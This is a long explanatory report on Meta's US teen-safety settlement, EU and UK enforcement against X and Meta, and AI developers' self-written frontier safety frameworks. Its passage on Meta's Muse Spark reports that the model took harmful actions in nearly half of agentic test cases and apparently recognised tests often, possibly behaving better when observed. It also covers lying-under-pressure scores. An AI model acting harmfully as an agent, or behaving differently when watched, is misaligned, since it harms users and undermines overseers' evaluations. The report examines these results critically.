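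Meta has publicly urged its rivals to take steps that would cost Meta another $5 billion. The newsletter Platformer compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. A platform may lose teenagers to the others if it alone limits their time, but none gains an advantage if all have the same limits. The settlement reduces Meta's payments if its rivals stay out, which would partly make up for losing users to them.

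There is good evidence that teenagers' use of other apps matters. In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in November 2026, Dimitri Christakis, Lauren Hale and colleagues estimated the effect of the rules using phone records from 1,803 young Android users. Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of the participants' social media time.

| Rule | Meta's apps only | Meta's apps, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube |
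|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit: share of all participants affected | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. block: share of the apps' users affected | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Notifications off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.: share affected | 64.4% | 86.2% |

The night block therefore affects most users of Meta's apps, while the two-hour limit would rarely apply. On days when participants exceeded that limit on Meta's apps, it would have cut their use by a median of 58 minutes, according to Segye Ilbo's *청소년 SNS 이용 제한, 5개 플랫폼으로 확대해야*. The researchers also found about as much use between 10 p.m. and midnight, when the apps will still be available, as in the six hours that Meta must block.

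These estimates assume that teenagers do not change their habits, but Hale warned that they could move to other apps. The data also leave out iPhones and may miss use on other devices. Both named researchers have served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits. Still, their conclusion supports Meta's argument that the limits need its rivals' cooperation (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

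The condition still leaves Meta with a comfortable outcome if its rivals refuse. It would pay about $5 billion less, keep the looser limits and be able to drop the two most important ones after five years. Many of the states are also suing TikTok, YouTube and Snap, so they can push those companies towards similar terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states would not be satisfied until they had addressed the problems in "the entire industry".

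### Meta's announcement and the court's terms

In its announcement, Meta described the deal as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" and said it had "partnered" with the attorneys general to set an industry standard. The three takeaways at the top of the announcement cover the new limits and the appeal to rivals, but not the auditor, the court's power to enforce the terms, or the ban on misleading statements.

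The claim of continuity is partly accurate. Teen Accounts already muted notifications at night, and several other terms require Meta to maintain what it was doing, including private accounts by default and content settings inspired by film ratings. But Meta could previously have withdrawn these protections whenever it wished. Other terms go well beyond what it had offered:

| Subject | Meta's voluntary tool | Judgment |
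|---|---|---|
| Use at night | A screen suggesting a break | Apps blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Notifications at night | Muted in Instagram's Teen Accounts | Muted on both apps, as a legal duty |
| Evidence that tools work | Meta's own statements | An independent auditor with access to records and staff |
| Claims about safety | Meta's choice of words, under general consumer law | A specific court order against misleading claims |

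Meta accepted these terms during a trial in which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reported that, the day before the settlement, lawyers had asked Mosseri about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. The question doesn't prove that his team did so, but the timing of the settlement makes the announcement's word "partnered" misleading. The announcement serves to repair Meta's image, while the judgment it describes contains specific, enforceable commitments. Someone who reads only the announcement could easily dismiss those commitments as publicity or credit Meta with volunteering them.

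### Criticisms of the settlement

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement kept some evidence out of open court. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcomed many of the terms but would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could learn more about what Meta knew. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, argued that product changes and transparency would achieve more than money. A verdict for the states could have established what Meta knew, but it would have taken longer, and Meta could have appealed. Engstrom thought legislatures would have struggled to impose some of the changes the states obtained.

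The auditor's independence is also a concern, because Meta pays the auditor and chooses it jointly with a committee of states. However, the auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries of the findings. A more practical weakness is that the auditor cannot see legally privileged records, such as confidential exchanges with lawyers. If Meta claims privilege too broadly, the auditor could miss the most important documents. At the hearing where she approved the deal, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege.

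Civil-liberties groups object to the rules on content. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned that attorneys general may be able to enforce restrictions on "age inappropriate content", which Meta has already struggled to apply without hiding information about sexuality, reproductive healthcare and abortion. Some critics argue that courts would strike down several of the design rules as unconstitutional if a legislature had passed them. Defenders reply that Meta agreed to the rules, and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, herself a critic, accepts that this largely closes the constitutional question. But Meta's consent is not consent from the teenagers who lose access to lawful information, and Ruane said it was unclear whether affected users can challenge the settlement.

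Age checks create a conflict between protection and privacy. EFF objects that the settlement makes Meta collect, analyse and keep more information about teenagers, and Ruane expects more surveillance of all users. But the limits depend on these checks. Meta wants app stores to verify ages and pass the information to apps. This would spare each app from doing its own checks but also move the duty to other companies.

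Some critics also doubt how much the settlement changes the apps. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argued that Meta had avoided a drastic redesign and shifted much of the burden to parents. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called the optional feed a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. She noted that users tend to dislike chronological feeds, and said she would have preferred one that users could customise. The daily limit and night block are stronger because they apply unless a parent intervenes. Meta must look for secondary accounts, but an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) warned that determined teenagers may still find ways around the restrictions.

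### What Meta has to deliver, and when

In early December 2026 the judgment is in force, but the main deadlines for changing the apps are still ahead. Counting from 27 August, the approximate dates are:

| Deadline | Change |
|---|---|
| Late December 2026 | Offer teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations |
| Late February 2027 | Introduce the night block, at the end of a six-month period for product changes |
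| Late August 2027 | Have the age-assurance system in operation |

Christakis and colleagues proposed using their estimates as a baseline for judging the limits once the limits take effect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the settlement also provides for an independent research foundation, which will receive data from Meta about users who consent. Those users may differ from other teenagers, especially from those who hide their age or use a second account. Researchers will need to measure sleep and time on rival apps, as well as time on Instagram, to find out whether the limits help.

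## What X and Meta report and promise to European regulators

In the United States, Meta accepted an independent auditor only in the middle of a trial. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required both Meta and X to assess their own risks and undergo an outside audit every year. British law similarly requires them to assess risks. Both companies have also made promises to regulators in Brussels and London, and the first results are coming in.

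### How a platform assesses its own risks

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Board consists of the national regulators who help the European Commission enforce the law. Facebook, Instagram and X all exceed the threshold.

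Article 34 of the law, reproduced in Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025), requires a platform to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from its service "and its related systems", including its algorithms, and from how people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

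According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, a company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching a function likely to affect these risks. An independent organisation audits its compliance every year, and the company answers the auditor's recommendations in a further report. The company publishes all these documents within three months of receiving the audit. It may leave out details that are confidential or would endanger security or users, but must justify each omission to the Commission, which can treat an unjustified one as a breach.

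The company hires its own auditor under the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). According to the recitals, as published by Lexaris, the auditor should have a high but not absolute level of confidence that it has not missed any errors or omissions. The company also makes the first decision about what its assessment covers. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reported that an official overview of the risks on large platforms had concluded that the companies' measures were proving effective despite the scale of the problems. To the extent that such an overview relies on what the companies report, it will miss whatever they leave out.

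When the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. The case can end with promises from the company that the Commission makes legally binding, or with a decision against the company and a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for Meta would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

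### The service X left out

None of X's three yearly reports assesses Grok, which X's users can access in three variants. Vergnolle, who has studied the reports, argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system, and Article 34 covers both. The argument is strong for the Grok account, which replies to users on X, but weaker for the standalone app, which people can use without visiting X. The Commission has not yet decided how far Article 34 extends, and if platforms can decide that themselves, they can leave their riskiest products out of their reports.

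X introduced the button for editing any picture only in late December 2025, and it could fairly answer that its third report would already have been complete by then under the DSA's timetable. But Grok was operating on X well before that, and the DSA also required X to assess the risks before launching anything likely to have a critical effect on them.

In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because it had concluded that its controls were managing the risk. The rating probably refers to the risk that remains after safeguards, so it can be no more reliable than X's opinion of those safeguards. Vergnolle also found that X mostly treated the protection of minors as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. That approach overlooks a child who has no account but whose photograph someone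 else uploads and alters.

### The risk Meta reported four times

Meta reported scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments of Facebook and Instagram, but the risk stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. Its investigation showed that millions of deceptive advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

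In some of these advertisements, an AI-generated likeness of a public figure claims to have become rich from an investment. The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. It also found that Meta had not adapted its systems to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

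Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote that the company "flat out" rejected the findings. He said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures are compatible with the Commission's. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it would be the same even if Meta had missed as many as it removed. An advertisement can also deceive many people before anyone reports it or Meta finds it. To judge the defence, the Commission would need to know how often users still see scams and whether that rate has fallen.

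The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind the advertisements it shows. That would take staff and money, and Meta would lose some advertisers. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches.

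The best-known violation concerns X's blue checkmark. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission considered this a deceptive design that made impersonation and other scams easier.

The other two breaches limited what outsiders could learn about X. Its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, which kept researchers from using it to look for threats. X also obstructed researchers who wanted its public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically). X had few staff to handle requests, and its narrow reading of "systemic risk" reduced the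 number of projects that qualified. Both breaches make it harder for outsiders to check what X writes about itself in its risk reports.

The fine was about $137 million, roughly 8% of X's advertising sales in 2025. SpaceX took in more than that per day in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would hardly change its behaviour, so the effect of the decision depends mainly on the fixes it requires.

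### X's action plan

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* records. X's action plan covers the advertising archive and researcher access. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists its contents:

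| Subject | What X promised |
|---|---|
| Advertising archive | Better search, faster responses, more information about each advertisement, and access through a programming interface |
| Applications from researchers | Better and faster screening |
| Public data for eligible researchers | Free access, and no contractual ban on scraping |
| Checks | An independent external audit, with a duty to carry out all its recommendations |

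In its opinion of 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services considered the proposed changes partly adequate but found the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan in July anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. Its announcement does not list those points, so readers cannot tell whether they address the Board's objection to the audit measures. The audit is important because many of the promises concern the quality of a service, such as "improving" the screening of applications, and a weak auditor could accept almost any change as an improvement.

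X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes, and must then submit the audit. Researchers can check the changes independently by applying for data and seeing how long X takes and whether it refuses.

X is meanwhile asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, arguing that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies that are not present or operating in its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That argument is hard to make for X, which serves tens of millions of people in the Union through an Irish company. American officials have also criticised the DSA as censorship. That objection has some force against duties that push platforms to remove posts, but X can comply with all three parts of this decision without removing any.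 The Commission replied that it had a solid case and plenty of evidence. If X wins, it may no longer have to keep the promises in its plan.

### X's promise to Ofcom

In Britain, X made public commitments after an Ofcom programme found illegal hate and terrorist content persisting on some of the largest platforms. Ofcom (2026) accepted them on 15 May. X promised to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. Both targets apply over a three-month period, and only to content reported through X's dedicated British tool. X also agreed to consult expert groups about its reporting systems, to block British access to accounts it determines are run by banned terrorist organisations, and to send Ofcom data every quarter for a year.

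X promised to "review and assess" the posts, so it can meet both targets without taking any down. Some of the groups that welcomed the announcement understood it to cover removal as well. The head of Tech Against Terrorism praised better "removal times", and the director of Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred, spoke of "targets for takedowns".

By October, X had submitted its first quarterly figures. Ofcom found that X appeared to be handling reports faster and was within the agreed times. But Ofcom had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X removed illegal content, and it had received mixed reports about whether X was still engaging with the experts. Ofcom planned to check X's figures against its own tests and to publish a further analysis early in the new year.

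### How 1,000 reports can meet both targets

An invented example shows how X could be on time while illegal posts stay up. Suppose users report 1,000 posts in three months, of which 600 are illegal. Platform A reviews 850 reports after 6 hours each and leaves the other 150 for five days. Its average is

(850 × 6 + 150 × 120) ÷ 1,000 = 23.1 hours

and it has reviewed exactly 85% within 48 hours, so it meets both targets. But its moderators are hurried or badly trained, and they remove only 200 of the illegal posts. Platform B takes 30 hours over every report and removes 540.

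| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review | 23.1 hours | 30 hours |
| Reviewed within 48 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Meets both time targets | Yes | No |
| Illegal posts removed | 200 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Illegal posts still up | 400 | 60 |

A process target, such as review time, measures what a company does, while an outcome target measures what happens to the hazard. One platform could keep a promise about review time and still leave up two-thirds of the illegal posts, and another could break the same promise and leave up only a tenth. The six-hour rule in Meta's American judgment is also a process target.

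Speed still matters, because a post that incites violence can do most of its damage within hours. Review time is also easy to measure, whereas people can disagree about whether a post is illegal. And a crude outcome target could make things worse. If X had to remove 90% of all reported posts, it would take down 900 of the 1,000, including at least 300 lawful ones. A fair measure needs both the share of illegal posts that the platform removes and the share of lawful posts that it leaves up. Someone other than the platform has to decide which posts in the sample are illegal.

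The promise is also narrower than X's existing legal duty. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must have systems designed to quickly remove the most serious kinds of illegal content once it becomes aware of such content, according to Ofcom's page on the Grok investigation. Ofcom announced no penalty for missing the time targets, but it can fine X for breaching that duty. The quarterly figures are useful mainly as evidence in such a case.

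### The dispute over outcome data

Ofcom had already asked for more revealing figures in February 2026, when it ordered X, Meta and TikTok to provide detailed data on their moderation. All three challenged the orders in court. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said it would cost millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. Meta said collecting information on this scale went beyond what was necessary or proportionate.

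The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October. The judges found that the companies had not sufficiently explained why the orders were so onerous, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*. The companies must now disclose how much content they act against, how many users, including children, were exposed to it, and what happened to British users' reports.

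From these figures, Ofcom could see that Platform A removed only 200 posts. It would still need its own tests to find out that the platform should have removed 600, because the other 400 would appear as reports that moderators had examined and rejected.

### Meta's new reporting tools

Meta recently settled one European case by promising to simplify how people report illegal content. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in October 2025. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The deadline falls almost three years after the case opened.

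Users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content. Under Meta's commitments, they will need no more than two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of having to give a legal explanation. Meta will also remove "emotionally manipulative" wording, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. Users who appeal a moderation decision will be able to explain why and attach up to three files.

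Meta avoided a fine and said the agreement followed "constructive discussions", according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. Its commitments are much easier to check than X's plan to improve its screening, because anyone in the EU with an account can count the clicks. They are also binding, so the Commission can fine Meta for breaking them. But they are process targets too. An easier form will probably bring Meta more reports, including reports of the scam advertisements in the other case, but the commitments don't require Meta to handle those reports well.

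Several European cases against Meta remain open:

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding against Meta |
| Addictive design, such as personalised recommendations and videos that play automatically | Preliminary finding against Meta |
| Keeping out children under 13 | The Commission alleges that Meta does too little, and Meta disagrees |
| Disinformation, the visibility of political content, and a tool for monitoring elections | Investigation continues |

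The German news site inSüdthüringen counted 20 cases in which the Commission had reached a preliminary finding under the DSA, but fines against only three companies: X, Temu and AliExpress. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than punishment for its own sake. Some of the other cases are unfinished, and others, like Meta's, ended in binding promises. Still, the count suggests that a company can expect years to pass before it has to pay anything, which reduces the expected loss from breaking the rules.

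### Instagram Instants

In May 2026 Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing content that disappears once someone has viewed it. British law requires platforms to update their risk assessments before making any significant change. On 6 October Ofcom opened its first formal investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act, to determine whether the company had carried out "suitable and sufficient" assessments of illegal content and of the risks to children before the launch.

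Meta answered that it had conducted "a risk analysis" and briefed Ofcom several times beforehand, according to LBC's *Ofcom opens investigation into Meta over potential failure to comply*. It also pointed out that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding, and that Teen Account settings apply automatically. These may be good safeguards, and Ofcom has not alleged that the feature harmed anyone. The dispute is about whether Meta's analysis met the legal standard, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing the analysis. A proper assessment is especially important for disappearing messages, because they leave less evidence for measuring any harm later.

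If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order Meta to remedy it and can fine the company up to the same limit as in the Grok investigation. In a separate case, Meta is challenging how Ofcom calculates potential fines, and the court has yet to rule.

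## Safety frameworks the companies write for themselves

Regulators in the EU and UK tell large platforms which kinds of risk to assess, but for the most dangerous abilities of AI models, developers have largely chosen the risks, tests and consequences themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, is the earliest of the three companies' safety frameworks. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, after developers promised such documents at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Lawmakers now use the frameworks as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so the wording also matters outside the companies.

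### From a danger to a decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' frameworks, found the same parts in many of them. A company first names a danger, such as a biological attack, and works out how a model could help cause it. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. It also tests the model, preferably a version that rarely refuses requests, to see what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

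People at the company then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions, and test those too. Finally, they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or, in the worst cases, to keep developing it.

Test results alone aren't enough to make these decisions. An exam on viruses measures knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Someone has to judge how much real danger a score indicates, and in all three frameworks that person works for the company that wants to release the model.

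### The three documents compared

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. When OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the successor to its Risk Management Framework, took effect on 30 June 2026.

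| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | High: release only with tested safeguards. Critical: the same condition for further development | No published levels; risks must be "acceptable" |
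| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named |
| Outside checks | Independent testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Outside experts "where appropriate" | No outside audit |
| If the company breaks its rules | Internal investigation and "proportional corrective action" | Staff can report it internally, with protection from retaliation | Internal compliance reviews |

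None of the three companies commits to using an independent auditor or sets a penalty for breaking its framework. At Meta, reports of a breach go to an internal governance team and to the two officials who approve releases. An employee who thinks those officials broke the rules can report it anonymously, but the officials will still receive the report.

The companies also differ on how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it wants the worst risks to get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers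 smaller harms.

### OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. This baseline is sensible because if OpenAI used the latest tools instead, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold just because a rival already sold a similar one.

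OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial. The scores inform the decision but do not determine it, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

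If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

The word "sufficiently" leaves the most room for discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be, so the framework "isn’t much of a commitment". Suppose users make 10,000 dangerous requests. A filter that stops 90% lets 1,000 through, while one that stops 99.9% lets 10 through. OpenAI could call either filter sufficient without contradicting its framework. OpenAI does tell staff to set a target for each safeguard, but they choose it case by case.

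The Critical threshold has the strongest wording in the three documents. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, it had not written that standard in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. The length of a halt would therefore depend partly on how soon OpenAI finished its own rules. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra.

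### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta launched its model Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how Meta applied its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, from testing to release. Meta and outside specialists designed tasks that would normally hold an attacker back, such as making a toxic agent or planning its delivery. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to an attack, and rated the model "high risk" before safeguards.

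Meta then added refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, the finished product refused 98%, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The framework gives 80% as an example of a passing score. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model.

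This account is more open than those in the other two frameworks, and the refusal rate is impressive, but no formula converts a refusal rate into a level of risk. Meta's specialists disagreed about which mistakes would make an attack fail, so the published scores leave those mistakes out. Meta also postponed a full assessment of help with new kinds of biological agent, on the grounds that the product had no programming interface. However, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered selected users a private preview of one.

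Other pass marks were easier to meet. In a test of whether models take harmful actions when working as agents, Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, just under Meta's sample limit of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. On MASK, which measures whether models lie under pressure, Meta's sample minimum for honesty is 40%, and the worst of the four models it compared scored 44%. Meta describes these limits as illustrative, and they apply only to models with certain abilities. Meta dated the framework one day before the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limits before or after it knew the scores.

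The tests may also be less reliable than they look. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users. Meta found signs of this in 3 of 20 evaluations, none concerning dangerous abilities, and decided that it was "not a blocking concern". That decision may well have been right, but Meta had published no numerical limit for this problem.

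### xAI's limit of one answer in twenty

From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI had the simplest rule of the three companies on biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, describes an internal set of harmless and restricted questions that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

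The limit was generous. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions at random, someone who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Attackers can also reword a question a model has refused. The limit on dishonesty was even looser, since a model that lied in 49% of cases on MASK would have passed.

xAI also allowed itself to set a bad result aside. It wrote that for some releases the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. There is a reasonable case for this, because a model that is good at hacking can help defenders if only trusted people get it. But the same sentence could excuse almost any release.

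The June 2026 version removes the numbers. xAI now promises to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", without saying who decides. The text refers to risk tiers but doesn't publish them. It also adds a full risk assessment at least once a year and incident reports to the authorities where the law requires them. But xAI can defend nearly any result as "acceptable", whereas a regulator or whistleblower could compare test results with the old numerical limit, lax as it was.

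### How the rules changed

| Date | Version | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Includes persuasion among the dangers |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta, first version | "Stop" at the critical threshold |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI, draft | Applies only to models not yet in development |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Drops persuasion; clause about rivals |
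| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Replaces the draft; numerical limits |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, renamed framework | Refers to California's new law; keeps the numerical limits |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, second version | Adds loss of control; replaces "Stop" |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, current version | Adds manipulation; removes numerical limits |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) promised an updated version "within three months", which meant by about 10 May. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared more than three months after that. The draft's scope was odder than its delay. xAI later disclosed that it had begun training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024. On a literal reading, therefore, the draft applied to neither of them.

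OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework drew the most attention in 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The first version had set a Critical threshold for a model persuasive "enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed a response from society as a whole. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it moved the subject to its other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society also has to respond but denied that this excused OpenAI.

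Regulation has since brought harmful manipulation back into the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for its legal obligations, covers it, and xAI took the category from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can't remove a category from someone else's rules by publishing a new version, as it can with a voluntary document.

Meta's second version is harder to judge because it tightened one part and softened another. Under the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. The new version also treats a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a lower and better threshold.

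Meta softened its response to critical risks. The earlier text read "we will stop development" if Meta could not reduce such a risk. The new heading is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue only if the risks are "within acceptable levels". The two versions are logically close, since a risk that Meta cannot reduce still rules out continuing. They differ more in practice, because a manager can now start by looking for mitigations that will pass instead of having to justify continuing.

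Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous" but did not mention the change to "Stop". The change log lists the change without explaining it, although Meta promises in the same document to justify its modifications.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI said it might lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer released a system with High or Critical ability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously. It would also have to announce the change, ensure that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk", and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says keeping stronger safeguards is a way to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety".

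The argument for such a clause is that safeguards at one company achieve little once the same help is available elsewhere. A similar argument applies to pausing, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one will still release the dangerous model, with weaker safeguards. Developers also argue that fixed rules would become outdated. Meta calls the testing of AI models a "nascent science", and a threshold based on a poor test could halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

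Critics answer that if every developer promises to keep its safeguards only as long as its rivals do, the promises bind no one. Once one company drops its safeguards, or a newcomer enters without any, the others are free to drop theirs, so the least careful company sets the standard for all.

OpenAI's clause is better than that, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards just above the rival's and to disclose any weakening of them. But if the rival is very careless, safeguards just above its level are still weak, and small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one careless release creates a 2% yearly chance of a severe attack, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can call its own addition insignificant, but together they raise the chance to 3%.

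Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not formally invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because of what its rivals had released.

Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but readers can confirm at least Meta's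 change of wording in the company's own change log.

The case against pausing alone is strongest for a developer that is behind its rivals or level with them. A developer that is several months ahead can use some of that time on safety without losing its lead, and its pause would ease the pressure on competitors who cite the leader as their reason to hurry. The argument also depends on each company believing that it is the careful one. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none has a reason to stop first.

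### Models without their reports

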